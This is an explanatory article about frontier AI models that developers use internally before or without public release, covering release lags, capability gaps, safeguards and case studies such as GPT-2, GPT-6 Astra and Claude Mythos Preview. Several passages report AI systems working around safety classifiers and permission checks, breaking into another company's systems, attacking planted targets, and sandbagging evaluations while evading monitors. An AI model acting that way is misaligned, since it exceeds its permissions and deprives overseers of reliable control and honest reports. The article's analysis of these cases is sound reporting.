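# Unreleased frontier AI models and how far they are ahead of public ones

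## What is an unreleased frontier model?

An unreleased frontier model is one that already runs inside a developer but that the public cannot use. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build the best-known ones and sell access through chat applications and through interfaces that other companies' software can call. Before a release, the developer's staff test the model and usually use it on their own projects. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes this period as weeks or months, though some models are never released.

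Most people judge the state of AI by the models they can try, so their picture of it is always somewhat outdated. It is hard to say how outdated, because the companies hold nearly all the evidence and publish little of it, and because "unreleased" can refer to a half-trained prototype or to a system that a company's engineers have relied on every day for months.

### From the training run to general release

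The first stage of training a model is pretraining, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment of a text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (a system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and risks) lists the material for one such run: public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably do what a user asks. A developer may drop a model at this stage because the run went wrong or because the result is no better than what it already has.

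Post-training makes the base model usable. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, an automatic check or another model scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Code and mathematics suit this method because a computer can often check the answer. Recent gains in capability come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report. A developer can therefore keep improving one pretrained model for months, and there may be no obvious day when it is finished.

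While developing a model, engineers save copies of it, which Anthropic calls snapshots, and make variants for special purposes. One variant, the "helpful-only" version, has no safeguards, so that testers can see what the model can do without them. Nearly all snapshots stay on the company's servers because later ones replace them.

Developers test a model while they are still training it. Anthropic did most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself, but it also had outside evaluators test versions of the model with harmlessness training, without it, or both. If the results are bad, the developer may train the model further or decide not to release it.

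Internal deployment begins when staff use the model for real work, such as writing the company's code or running its experiments. It overlaps with testing, because real work also tests the model. While Anthropic's staff were using Mythos 5.1, the company's monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. These and similar cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions, and Anthropic reported them in the system card as evidence about the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the next version helped engineers before its launch with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. A company may never release a model it uses internally, for instance if a better successor is ready before the company has prepared the launch, or if the model costs more to run than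 customers would pay.

Some models then go into limited release, which gives access only to selected outside organisations. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview at this stage in April 2026. General release opens a model to anyone who signs up or pays, usually with safeguards.

### Four things that people call unreleased

An unfinished version is a snapshot of a model partway through training. It is probably weaker than the final product on most tasks, but it may be stronger on some. Developers can use a model before they have added its safeguards, and safeguards often reduce capability, as Stix, Pistillo and colleagues point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). A leaked or published score from an unfinished version is therefore weak evidence about the model the company is about to sell.

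Research experiments are models or systems that a team builds to try out a method, often in one field. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it had another model that had reached gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reported that OpenAI would not release this model for months. A later example is Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician", which the research group Epoch AI lists as unreleased, with a publication date of 8 May 2026 and no score for general capability. An experiment can be far ahead of every public model in mathematics while nobody outside the company knows how well it performs in other fields.

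When people ask how far ahead the companies are, most have in mind a finished model awaiting release. The standard example is GPT-4, which OpenAI had internally for six months before launching it in 2023. The public knew about OpenAI's o3 for nearly four months before its release. Epoch AI dates OpenAI's first publication about the model to 20 December 2024 and its release to 16 April 2025.

Finally, some models are meant only for internal use. AI Frontiers gives the example of "Gemini for Google", a coding assistant that Google trained on its own proprietary data for its own engineers. Meta likewise used a tool called TestGen-LLM on the code of Instagram and Facebook. This group also includes helpful-only versions and models used as teachers in distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation lets a company pass on much of a large model's ability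 to a smaller one that is cheaper to run. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes a researcher who expects companies to train a big base model, keep it, and sell only the cheaper models distilled from it. This is one interviewee's forecast, but doing it would not be technically difficult.

A model can move from one of these groups to another, as when a company intends to release a model but then finds that its successor has overtaken it. Anthropic has at least one model from 2022 that it never released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, which summarises an investigation by the AI safety research organisation METR. An Anthropic employee also told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before OpenAI launched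 ChatGPT. The two accounts may concern the same model. The employee's comparison is a recollection with no test score to support it, so it is better evidence that a comparable model existed than of the exact size of the lead. Outsiders often know even less. They may have only a codename and a date, as with Anthropic's "Model 2", whose training ended in July 2026, and they cannot tell from those whether the company ever meant to sell the model.

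Writers also disagree about how "unreleased" relates to "internally deployed". Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, notes that this exclusive use may be a phase before public release or last for the model's whole lifetime. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) rejects the exclusivity requirement. It counts any model that performs "privileged tasks" inside the developer: AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research, and maintaining the core infrastructure. Under this definition, a company can deploy a model internally while also selling it, and "unreleased" is reserved for models available only, or almost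 only, to the developer.

Their usage is clearer. If a model edits the code that trains its successor, a mistake is about as dangerous whether or not customers can chat with that model. But whether the model is for sale greatly affects how hard it is for outsiders to find out what it can do.

### Benchmarks and capability indexes

Determining whether one model is ahead of another requires testing both. One way to compare them is with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark, for example, measures how many of 1,829 publicly known software vulnerabilities a model can find again. Claude Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards switched off, found 81.3%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Each benchmark covers one kind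 of skill, and it reveals little about which of the best models is ahead once they all score close to the maximum.

A capability index is meant to avoid both problems by combining many benchmarks into a single score. The best known is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. ECI scores mean little on their own. For reference, the original GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 126, GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150 and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) scores 158. These scores are estimates. Epoch AI's confidence intervals are 146 to 158 for GPT-5 and 155 to 166 for GPT-5.5, so they overlap slightly even though the models are more than eight months apart.

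### Release lag and capability gap

Release lag is the time between a model's first internal use and its general release. The capability gap is the difference in ability, on a stated test, between the best internal model and the best model in general release. Lag is a length of time and the gap is a number of points, and the rate of progress connects them:

capability gap ≈ release lag × rate of progress

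If a company releases every model after the same delay, its best public model today is the one that was its best internal model one delay ago. The gap between its best internal and public models is the progress it has made since then. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by 2 index points a month, and each model goes on sale 3 months after staff start using it. The gap is then about 6 points. If progress doubled to 4 points a month and the delay stayed at 3 months, the gap would double to 12 points without the company becoming more secretive.

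That relation is only approximate because models arrive in steps. If the invented company instead finished a new model every six months, each 12 points better than the last, and put it on sale three months later, average progress would still be 2 points a month and the average gap would still be 6 points. But on any given day the gap would be either 12 points, while a new model awaited release, or zero, after its release and before the next one existed. An estimate of the gap therefore needs a date. The relation also doesn't apply to a model that is never released, because it has no release lag, and it is misleading if the company sells a weaker version of the model its staff use.

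Published lags also need care because they do not all measure the same interval. Stix and colleagues describe the six months for GPT-4 as a period of internal availability, while Field, Douglas and Krueger describe them as time that OpenAI spent on safety research, risk assessment and iteration. Neither description establishes when OpenAI's staff first used the model for ordinary work. For Claude Mythos Preview, Delaney and colleagues give a lag of at least six weeks, which ends at the public announcement rather than at a general release. The four months for o3 start from a publication date, by which time the model had presumably been running inside OpenAI for a while.

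### The access gap

The public may not be able to use all the abilities of a model on general sale, because developers add safeguards to block dangerous uses. These safeguards include classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers. The access gap is the difference between what a model can do and what its safeguards let the public do with it.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 show the access gap clearly because they are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards in those fields. If a Fable user asks for help with a high-risk task such as writing an exploit, classifiers block the request and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Help Net Security reports that Claude Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. In effect, the user gets an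 earlier-generation model, but only for that request. A question about black holes, for example, should not be blocked.

A company closes the capability gap by releasing a better model, but it can change the access gap just by changing its rules. In early testing, Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and it said the new safeguards were just as robust. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5.1's classifiers would block some benign requests out of caution. Its business customers can also use Mythos 5.2 indirectly, through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities.

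### Why the lead over open-weight models is a different quantity

Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish the weights of their models so that anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of these open-weight models have trailed the best closed models, whose weights the developer keeps, by an average of four months and 8 ECI points. This figure often turns up in discussions of unreleased models, but it only compares models that the public can use. A closed developer could have unreleased models a year ahead of its public ones without changing the figure.

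A developer's internal lead adds to the gap between public closed models and open-weight ones. If the best closed developer had the hypothetical three-month lag described above, its internal models would be roughly seven months ahead of the best open-weight models. That figure compares one company's private models with other companies' published ones, and the developers of open-weight models presumably have unreleased models too.

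The open-weight figure also can't provide the rate of progress needed to convert a lag into a gap. Eight points over four months suggests 2 points a month, but OpenAI's own models took eight and a half months to improve by about the same amount, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which is closer to 1 point a month. With a three-month lag, the gap would be 6 points at the first rate and 3 at the second.

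## Why would a developer keep its best model from the public?

A frontier model is expensive to train and brings in little money until customers can use it, so a developer usually needs a reason to hold one back. Companies and the analysts who follow them have given six. Criminals might misuse the model, or it might behave in ways its developer did not intend. It may cost too much to run. Rivals could copy it, or it could be worth more as a private tool than as a product. It may also be too narrow or unfinished to sell. More than one of these reasons often applies to the same model, and the company can choose to announce only the one that sounds best.

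### Danger of misuse: GPT-2

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back or control how people use them. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). The model could write a page or more of coherent prose, although only about half of its attempts were reasonable even on familiar topics. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam among the uses that worried the company.

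OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full weights, the training data and the training code. The company admitted that it was not sure this was the right decision, and that other researchers had the skill to reproduce the work. It hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first, and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

In May 2019 OpenAI adopted what it called staged release. It would publish larger versions one at a time and study the effects of each before releasing the next, while selected research partners worked with the unreleased versions.

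| Date (2019) | Largest version the public could download | Who had the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | OpenAI |
| May | 355 million | OpenAI and selected partners |
| August | 774 million | OpenAI and selected partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | Anyone |

The partners' results were mixed. In one experiment at Cornell University, 72% of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. But by August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had built their own copies of GPT-2, so withholding the original was becoming less effective.

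OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on 5 November 2019, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). By then, Cornell researchers had found that people rated its text only slightly more credible than the 774-million-parameter version's, at 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

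The delay lasted almost nine months. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought it was not particularly useful because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent. A company that withholds a model for safety gains roughly as much time as its competitors need to build an equivalent, which in 2019 was a few months.

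### The delay of Astra

OpenAI delayed Astra in August 2026 under a written policy, its Preparedness Framework. The framework, first published in December 2023, ties the precautions OpenAI must take to what a model can do. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, "High" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the next level, "Critical". The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and write working code to break in through them, all without human help. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

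On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and it announced this the next day. This fell short of finding that the model was Critical, but it was enough to trigger the policy. OpenAI expanded its testing, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal activities, including some training, that did not meet stricter security rules.

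OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September the model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws. While working on that test, Astra found and exploited two previously unreported flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over "several weeks" to strengthen the safeguards. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra now refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

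OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to organisations in Daybreak, its access programme for selected customers, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). ChatGPT Plus subscribers got the model a day later, though Notebookcheck found that they could use it only in the Work and Codex tools, not in ordinary chat. Amazon's cloud business put it on general sale on 8 September, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Only a small group of testers got the most advanced cybersecurity functions, with members of Daybreak Blue, a part of the Daybreak programme, due to get them next.

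The gap that remained after the release was therefore mostly in access. The first release came 27 days after the warning. Outsiders can't tell how many of those days were extra, because OpenAI had never announced a launch date.

### Doubts about the model's own behaviour

A model that can break into well-defended systems could do damage even without a criminal using it, if it pursued a task in ways its users had not authorised. General release increases this risk because many more copies of the model work on many more systems. OpenAI said the risk of Astra taking unauthorised actions also applied to internal development, so withholding a model from customers addresses only part of the risk.

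OpenAI had learned this in July 2026, when models it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that the break-in involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased, publicly unnamed model that OpenAI later deactivated. Astra was not involved. Concern about the unnamed model's behaviour is the obvious explanation for its shutdown, although OpenAI may never have meant to sell it. In August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

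Doubts about alignment can apparently delay a release without preventing it. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the break-in and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went for those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning, which the company's monitors read for signs of trouble, was less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected. OpenAI called the trend serious but released the model, citing evidence that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol in ordinary testing.

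### The cost of running a large model: Claude 3.5 Opus

A developer pays for a training run once, but it pays for computing power every time somebody uses the model. Suppose a company's chips can handle a million requests an hour with a medium-sized model. If a larger model needs five times the computing power for each request, the same chips can handle only 200,000. Unless customers will pay about five times as much per request for the larger model, the company earns more by selling the medium-sized one, even if it is worse.

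This is probably what happened to Claude 3.5 Opus. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 in three sizes, with Opus the largest and Sonnet the middle one. It released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June and said on its website that 3.5 Opus would follow "later this year", but by October it had removed that statement. In a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV in November 2024, a spokesperson called the removal a marketing decision to show only available models. That same week Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that "the plan is still to have a Claude 3.5 Opus" (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). No release followed, and *Everything we know* (2024), a page by the software vendor PromptLayer with later updates, still listed the model as unreleased in July 2026.

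Anthropic has said no more than that publicly. The claim that it finished training the model, and the explanations for why it then kept it, come from unnamed sources and analysts. One of Bloomberg's sources said that 3.5 Opus beat the older Opus on tests, but by less than it should have, given its size and how much it cost to build and run. A month later, Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) disagreed about the quality in *Scaling Laws*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They wrote that the model performed well and improved as much as expected for its size. But they too thought that selling it made no economic sense, because Anthropic could use it to improve the cheaper Sonnet.

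They wrote that Anthropic used the large model to generate synthetic training data for Sonnet and to help with reward modelling, which means scoring the smaller model's answers during reinforcement learning. They said this produced the much better Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024, which cost about the same to run as before.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei denied in January 2025 that a larger or more expensive model had played any part in training 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* treats this as a rejection of the whole story, but the denial may not cover the October version of Sonnet, which the analysts were writing about. Amodei said Sonnet was trained nine to twelve months earlier, in roughly the first four months of 2024, which fits the June version. The claim that a larger model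 helped train Sonnet rests on Patel and colleagues' account, whereas both outside accounts support the cost explanation.

It also fits what Amodei said in the interview about Anthropic's product line. The company aims to make each generation more capable at the same price, and the first 3.5 Sonnet was already smarter than Claude 3 Opus while costing about as much to run as the previous Sonnet. A large model released late may therefore have to compete with a cheaper one from the same developer.

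Anthropic cited danger when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, but a shortage of chips may also have influenced the decision. R&D World argued that limited computing power had probably contributed. Three days before the announcement, Anthropic had stopped its subscribers from using their plans with outside agent software, and a manager had spoken of capacity as something the company had to manage. This evidence is circumstantial, but the prices are also consistent with a shortage. Partners were to pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million received, while the version that went on general sale in June cost $10 and $50.

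### Private value, copying and unfinished work

If Patel and colleagues are right, Anthropic also used 3.5 Opus internally to help train Sonnet. In January 2025 The Algorithmic Bridge's *This Rumor About GPT-5 Changes Everything* applied the same reasoning to OpenAI and suggested that GPT-5 already existed and was worth more for training other models than as a product. The author called this pure speculation. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, so any advantage of keeping it private was not enough to make OpenAI withhold it permanently.

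Keeping a model private also prevents rivals from buying access and training their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. Patel and colleagues say distillation is one of the main reasons many Chinese and open-source developers caught up so quickly with GPT-4. If a developer sells only a smaller model distilled from its best one, competitors can copy the smaller model but have no access to the best one. The GPT-4 example is evidence of copying, but not of a developer withholding a model to prevent it. A company that withheld a finished model mainly for fear of distillation would have little reason to announce it.

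Developers hold back some models because they are not ready. In September 2024, OpenAI finished the first round of training on a very large model called Orion. According to the Bloomberg report, the model disappointed the company. It did poorly on coding questions unlike those in its training data, partly because it had too little code to train on. After months of post-training, OpenAI still did not think Orion was good enough to release. Other models are excellent at one thing but have no obvious buyer, such as the system that reached gold-medal level in mathematics while GPT-5 was going on sale.

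Even a successful model takes time to prepare for release. The steps Amodei lists include trials with early customers, safety tests by the company and by government institutes, and the engineering needed to run the model for the public. These steps are enough to explain a gap of some weeks between a model's completion and its release.

### What pushes a company to release

Revenue is the most obvious reason to release a model. A withheld model earns nothing from customers, and its value falls as competitors catch up. At launch, OpenAI priced Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the same as Anthropic's competing Fable models (Willison, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*).

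Competition also makes caution look pointless. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) mentions this withdrawal in its coverage of OpenAI's delay. OpenAI was under competitive pressure too, and Constellation Research judged that its releases had fallen behind the pace of its rivals and of open-weight developers.

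Developers also learn from users. Amodei said in the interview that someone could talk to a model 10,000 times and still miss some of its behaviours. Millions of customers find faults that a few thousand employees do not, and the customers' conversations can become training data. Patel and colleagues list user data as one of the things that went into the October Sonnet.

In September 2026 both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reported that Anthropic had responded to customer complaints by adjusting its safeguards to interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often. A company seeking investors has an interest in a model that rarely refuses paying customers.

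A developer may hold back a model to avoid losing staff. Several senior safety staff had left OpenAI by August, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without the pause.

### Is "too dangerous to release" advertising?

Warning that a model is dangerously powerful can also advertise it. Some researchers dismissed the GPT-2 decision as a publicity stunt in 2019, and Mythos Preview drew the same charge. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, called Anthropic's announcement "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to telling people that you have built a bomb and then offering them a shelter for $100 million, according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). By the end of the same month, OpenAI was preparing to give its own GPT-5.5-Cyber to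 "critical cyber defenders" (Çelebi, 2026), which suggests either that the danger was real or that both companies were using the same sales technique.

Critics without a commercial stake had better evidence. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* collected several findings. The model's much-reported attack on the Firefox browser worked only with common security features switched off. Hugging Face's chief executive reported that small open-weight models, when shown the flaws Anthropic had highlighted, "recovered much of the same analysis". AI critic Gary Marcus's *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* concluded that the model was only incrementally better than its predecessors and that "we were played". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that Anthropic had given no false-positive rate and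 had not compared the model with the code-scanning tools programmers already use.

The result with small models is weaker than it looks because those models started from flaws Mythos had already located, and finding a flaw in a large body of code is much harder than recognising one when shown the relevant code. Khlaaf's objection is more serious. Without a false-positive rate, nobody outside Anthropic could tell how much human checking each real discovery required.

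When Anthropic put a version with safeguards on general sale in June, Marcus returned to the subject in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, noting that the danger had apparently passed within two months and that Anthropic's valuation had risen sharply in the meantime. But Anthropic had said in April that it would try out new safeguards on a less capable model and then make models of this class widely available, so it had already planned a later release. The rise in valuation is weak evidence that Anthropic's fears were insincere, since investors would pay more for a very capable model either way.

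People with no stake in Anthropic's sales gave its caution some support. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said that AI-written security reports had been obviously wrong until about a month earlier, when that suddenly changed. He was talking about AI tools in general, not Mythos. The programmer Simon Willison thought that calling a model too dangerous was a great way to build buzz, but that the caution was probably warranted anyway. Axios reported in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* that some of Anthropic's own investors wanted Amodei to talk less about catastrophe, which suggests that such talk isn't simply good for business.

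Willison is probably right that the warning about Mythos can be both sincere and profitable. We can still ask which motive was decisive, because the two would lead to different behaviour. A company that fears misuse should set its limits before it has a product to promote. OpenAI did this with Astra, using a definition it had published well before the model existed. The evidence is weaker, though, because OpenAI also judges its own results and can rewrite the policy, as it was doing that August.

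A sincere company should also be willing to lose money by withholding a model. Limiting Mythos Preview would have cost Anthropic little if it lacked the chips to serve more people. Delaying Astra while competitors were releasing models faster presumably cost OpenAI more. In February 2019 OpenAI was a non-profit with no product to sell, so publicity for GPT-2 could bring it donors and recruits but not customers.

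The changes a developer makes between the warning and the release also help show why it delayed the model. Astra came out with measurably stronger refusals and with its most dangerous functions still restricted. If a company instead released the same model with no new protection as soon as it had spare chips, a chip shortage would explain the delay better than danger.

The most useful evidence would be an independent comparison before release. Outside testers would run the unrestricted model, older models and ordinary code scanners on the same software, with no hints about where the flaws are, and would count the false alarms. If the new model did much better than the rest, the warning would be justified, even if it also helped sales. A lack of disasters after release is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the safeguards worked or that there was never much danger.

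## What happened when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview?

Claude Mythos Preview is probably the best-documented case of a company using a frontier model while keeping it from the public. Anthropic published the date its staff began using the model, a long system card with test scores, and running counts of the software flaws the model found. It was the first time Anthropic had published a system card for a model it was not putting on general sale.

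### Fifteen weeks from first use to general release

Early training results suggested that the model would be unusually capable, and Anthropic worried that it might damage the company's own systems. With earlier models, staff could use a new snapshot as soon as its training-time tests looked good enough. This time Anthropic first held a 24-hour review, during which it kept the model out of tools such as Claude Code that would let the model act on a computer by itself.

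Specialists in alignment, security and the inner workings of models ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They replayed a week of Anthropic's internal coding requests to see how the model would handle them. They also tried to get it to steal its own weights or Anthropic's most important cryptographic keys, but it refused even under pressure. The team found no sign of consistent harmful goals, and research leaders lifted the block. Anthropic later described the review as a coarse check, and the most worrying behaviour was discovered only after staff began using the model for real work.

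Anthropic staff got an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. They then used it heavily for coding, security, generating data and training other models, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). In late March a leak revealed that the model existed. Anthropic announced it on 7 April and opened it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Anthropic gave access to the launch partners and more than 40 other organisations. The terms allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity.

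Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview mainly because the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and write working attacks on them with little human help. Unlike OpenAI with Astra, Anthropic was not following a written policy, so outsiders had no published threshold for predicting when the limits would end. It said that its rules on catastrophic risks did not require it to withhold the model, and it judged those risks to be low. On 22 May, Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that nobody, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model. On 9 June, it put Claude Fable 5 on general sale and gave Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) records that access to both stopped on 12 June because of a government order, and the company later restored it.

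Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview 42 days before its limited release and 105 days before the general release of Fable 5. The 105 days are how long staff had a model of this class before the public did. Mythos Preview itself has no release lag because Anthropic never put it on general sale. Fable 5 is a new model, so its lag began when staff first used it. If that was in early May, for example, the lag was about five weeks.

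Staff and partners first received the model 42 days apart, and they received different versions. Anthropic changed the training several times after February, partly because of problems staff had run into, so the version partners received in April was better than the one staff had started with.

### How far ahead was it?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its best public model was Claude Opus 4.6. The system card compares the two, along with the leading public models from OpenAI and Google:

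| Test (scores in %) | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 80.8 | 93.9 | – | 80.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 53.4 | 77.8 | 57.7 | 54.2 |
| USAMO 2026 (olympiad mathematics) | 42.3 | 97.6 | 95.2 | 74.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools (expert questions) | 40.0 | 56.8 | 39.8 | 44.4 |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 72.7 | 79.6 | 75.0 | – |
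| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.3 | 94.5 | 92.8 | 94.3 |

Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 ranges from 3 points on GPQA Diamond to 55 on the USAMO, the United States' mathematical olympiad. This spread is partly due to the tests themselves, since Opus 4.6 already answered 91.3% of the GPQA questions correctly and no model could have beaten it by more than 9 points. The GPQA lead looks larger when failures are compared. Mythos Preview got over a third fewer questions wrong than Opus 4.6, and on SWE-bench Verified it failed about two thirds fewer tasks.

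The size of the lead depends just as much on which public model is used for comparison. On the USAMO, Mythos Preview was far ahead of any model Anthropic sold, but only about 2 points ahead of GPT-5.4, which had scored 95.2%. The lead in software was more solid. On SWE-bench Pro, no public model in the comparison came within 20 points. Solutions to such tasks can leak into training data, so Anthropic removed the problems that any of its models might have memorised. At the main filter setting, this narrowed the lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points.

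Test conditions can also change a score as much as a new model does. Mythos Preview scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks. It scored 92.1% when Anthropic used a corrected version of the test and allowed about four times as long.

Anthropic's own capability index also had a wide margin of error for Mythos Preview, because most of its benchmarks were too easy for the model. By the same index, Anthropic's recent progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as its earlier progress, depending on where it divided the two periods. Any figure for the gap therefore has to come with the test, the public model used for comparison and the date.

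Public models kept improving while Mythos Preview stayed private, so the size of its lead depends on the date of the comparison. By June, Anthropic was selling Claude Opus 4.8, which cut the gap on SWE-bench Pro from 24 points to under 9. According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview on ArxivMath, a mathematics test, by 71.8% to 68.7%. It also did better on the hardest questions in a biology benchmark.

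### Epoch AI's review of its hacking skills

Anthropic limited access to the model because of its hacking ability, so the size of its lead matters most in hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found it a step up from earlier frontier models. Two days after Fable 5 came out, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) brought together the public evidence. It considered finding flaws and exploiting them separately, and the evidence was much stronger for exploiting them.

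Epoch AI collected about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation. In one of them, ExploitBench, a model is given 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs a web page's code. The score is based on how many of 16 steps the model completes on the way to running its own code. Epoch AI lowered the maximum score on some of the other benchmarks because not every flaw in them was exploitable. It then combined the results into a cybersecurity version of its capability index and drew a straight line through the scores since early 2025.

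Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. At the existing pace, a model as good at exploitation would have been expected around November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also came out in April, was three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

The seven-month figure compares Mythos Preview with a trend, not with the best public model. Subtracting GPT-5.5's result from Mythos Preview's suggests that Mythos Preview was roughly four months ahead. The intervals overlap, though, so the real difference could have been much smaller.

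The trend may also have been steepening. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. AISI found that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above even the faster trend, but could not tell whether this was a one-time jump. If progress has sped up, a model seven months ahead of the old trend may be less far ahead of the new one.

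Much of the lead in Epoch AI's result also comes from a few benchmarks: ExploitBench, a similar test called ExploitGym, AISI's simulated networks, and a test of attacks on cryptocurrency contracts. Anthropic built the cryptocurrency test and supported the development of ExploitBench and ExploitGym. AISI's networks are the most independent evidence, and Mythos Preview led on them too. It took over one of them, Cooling Tower, in three out of ten attempts, which no other model had managed.

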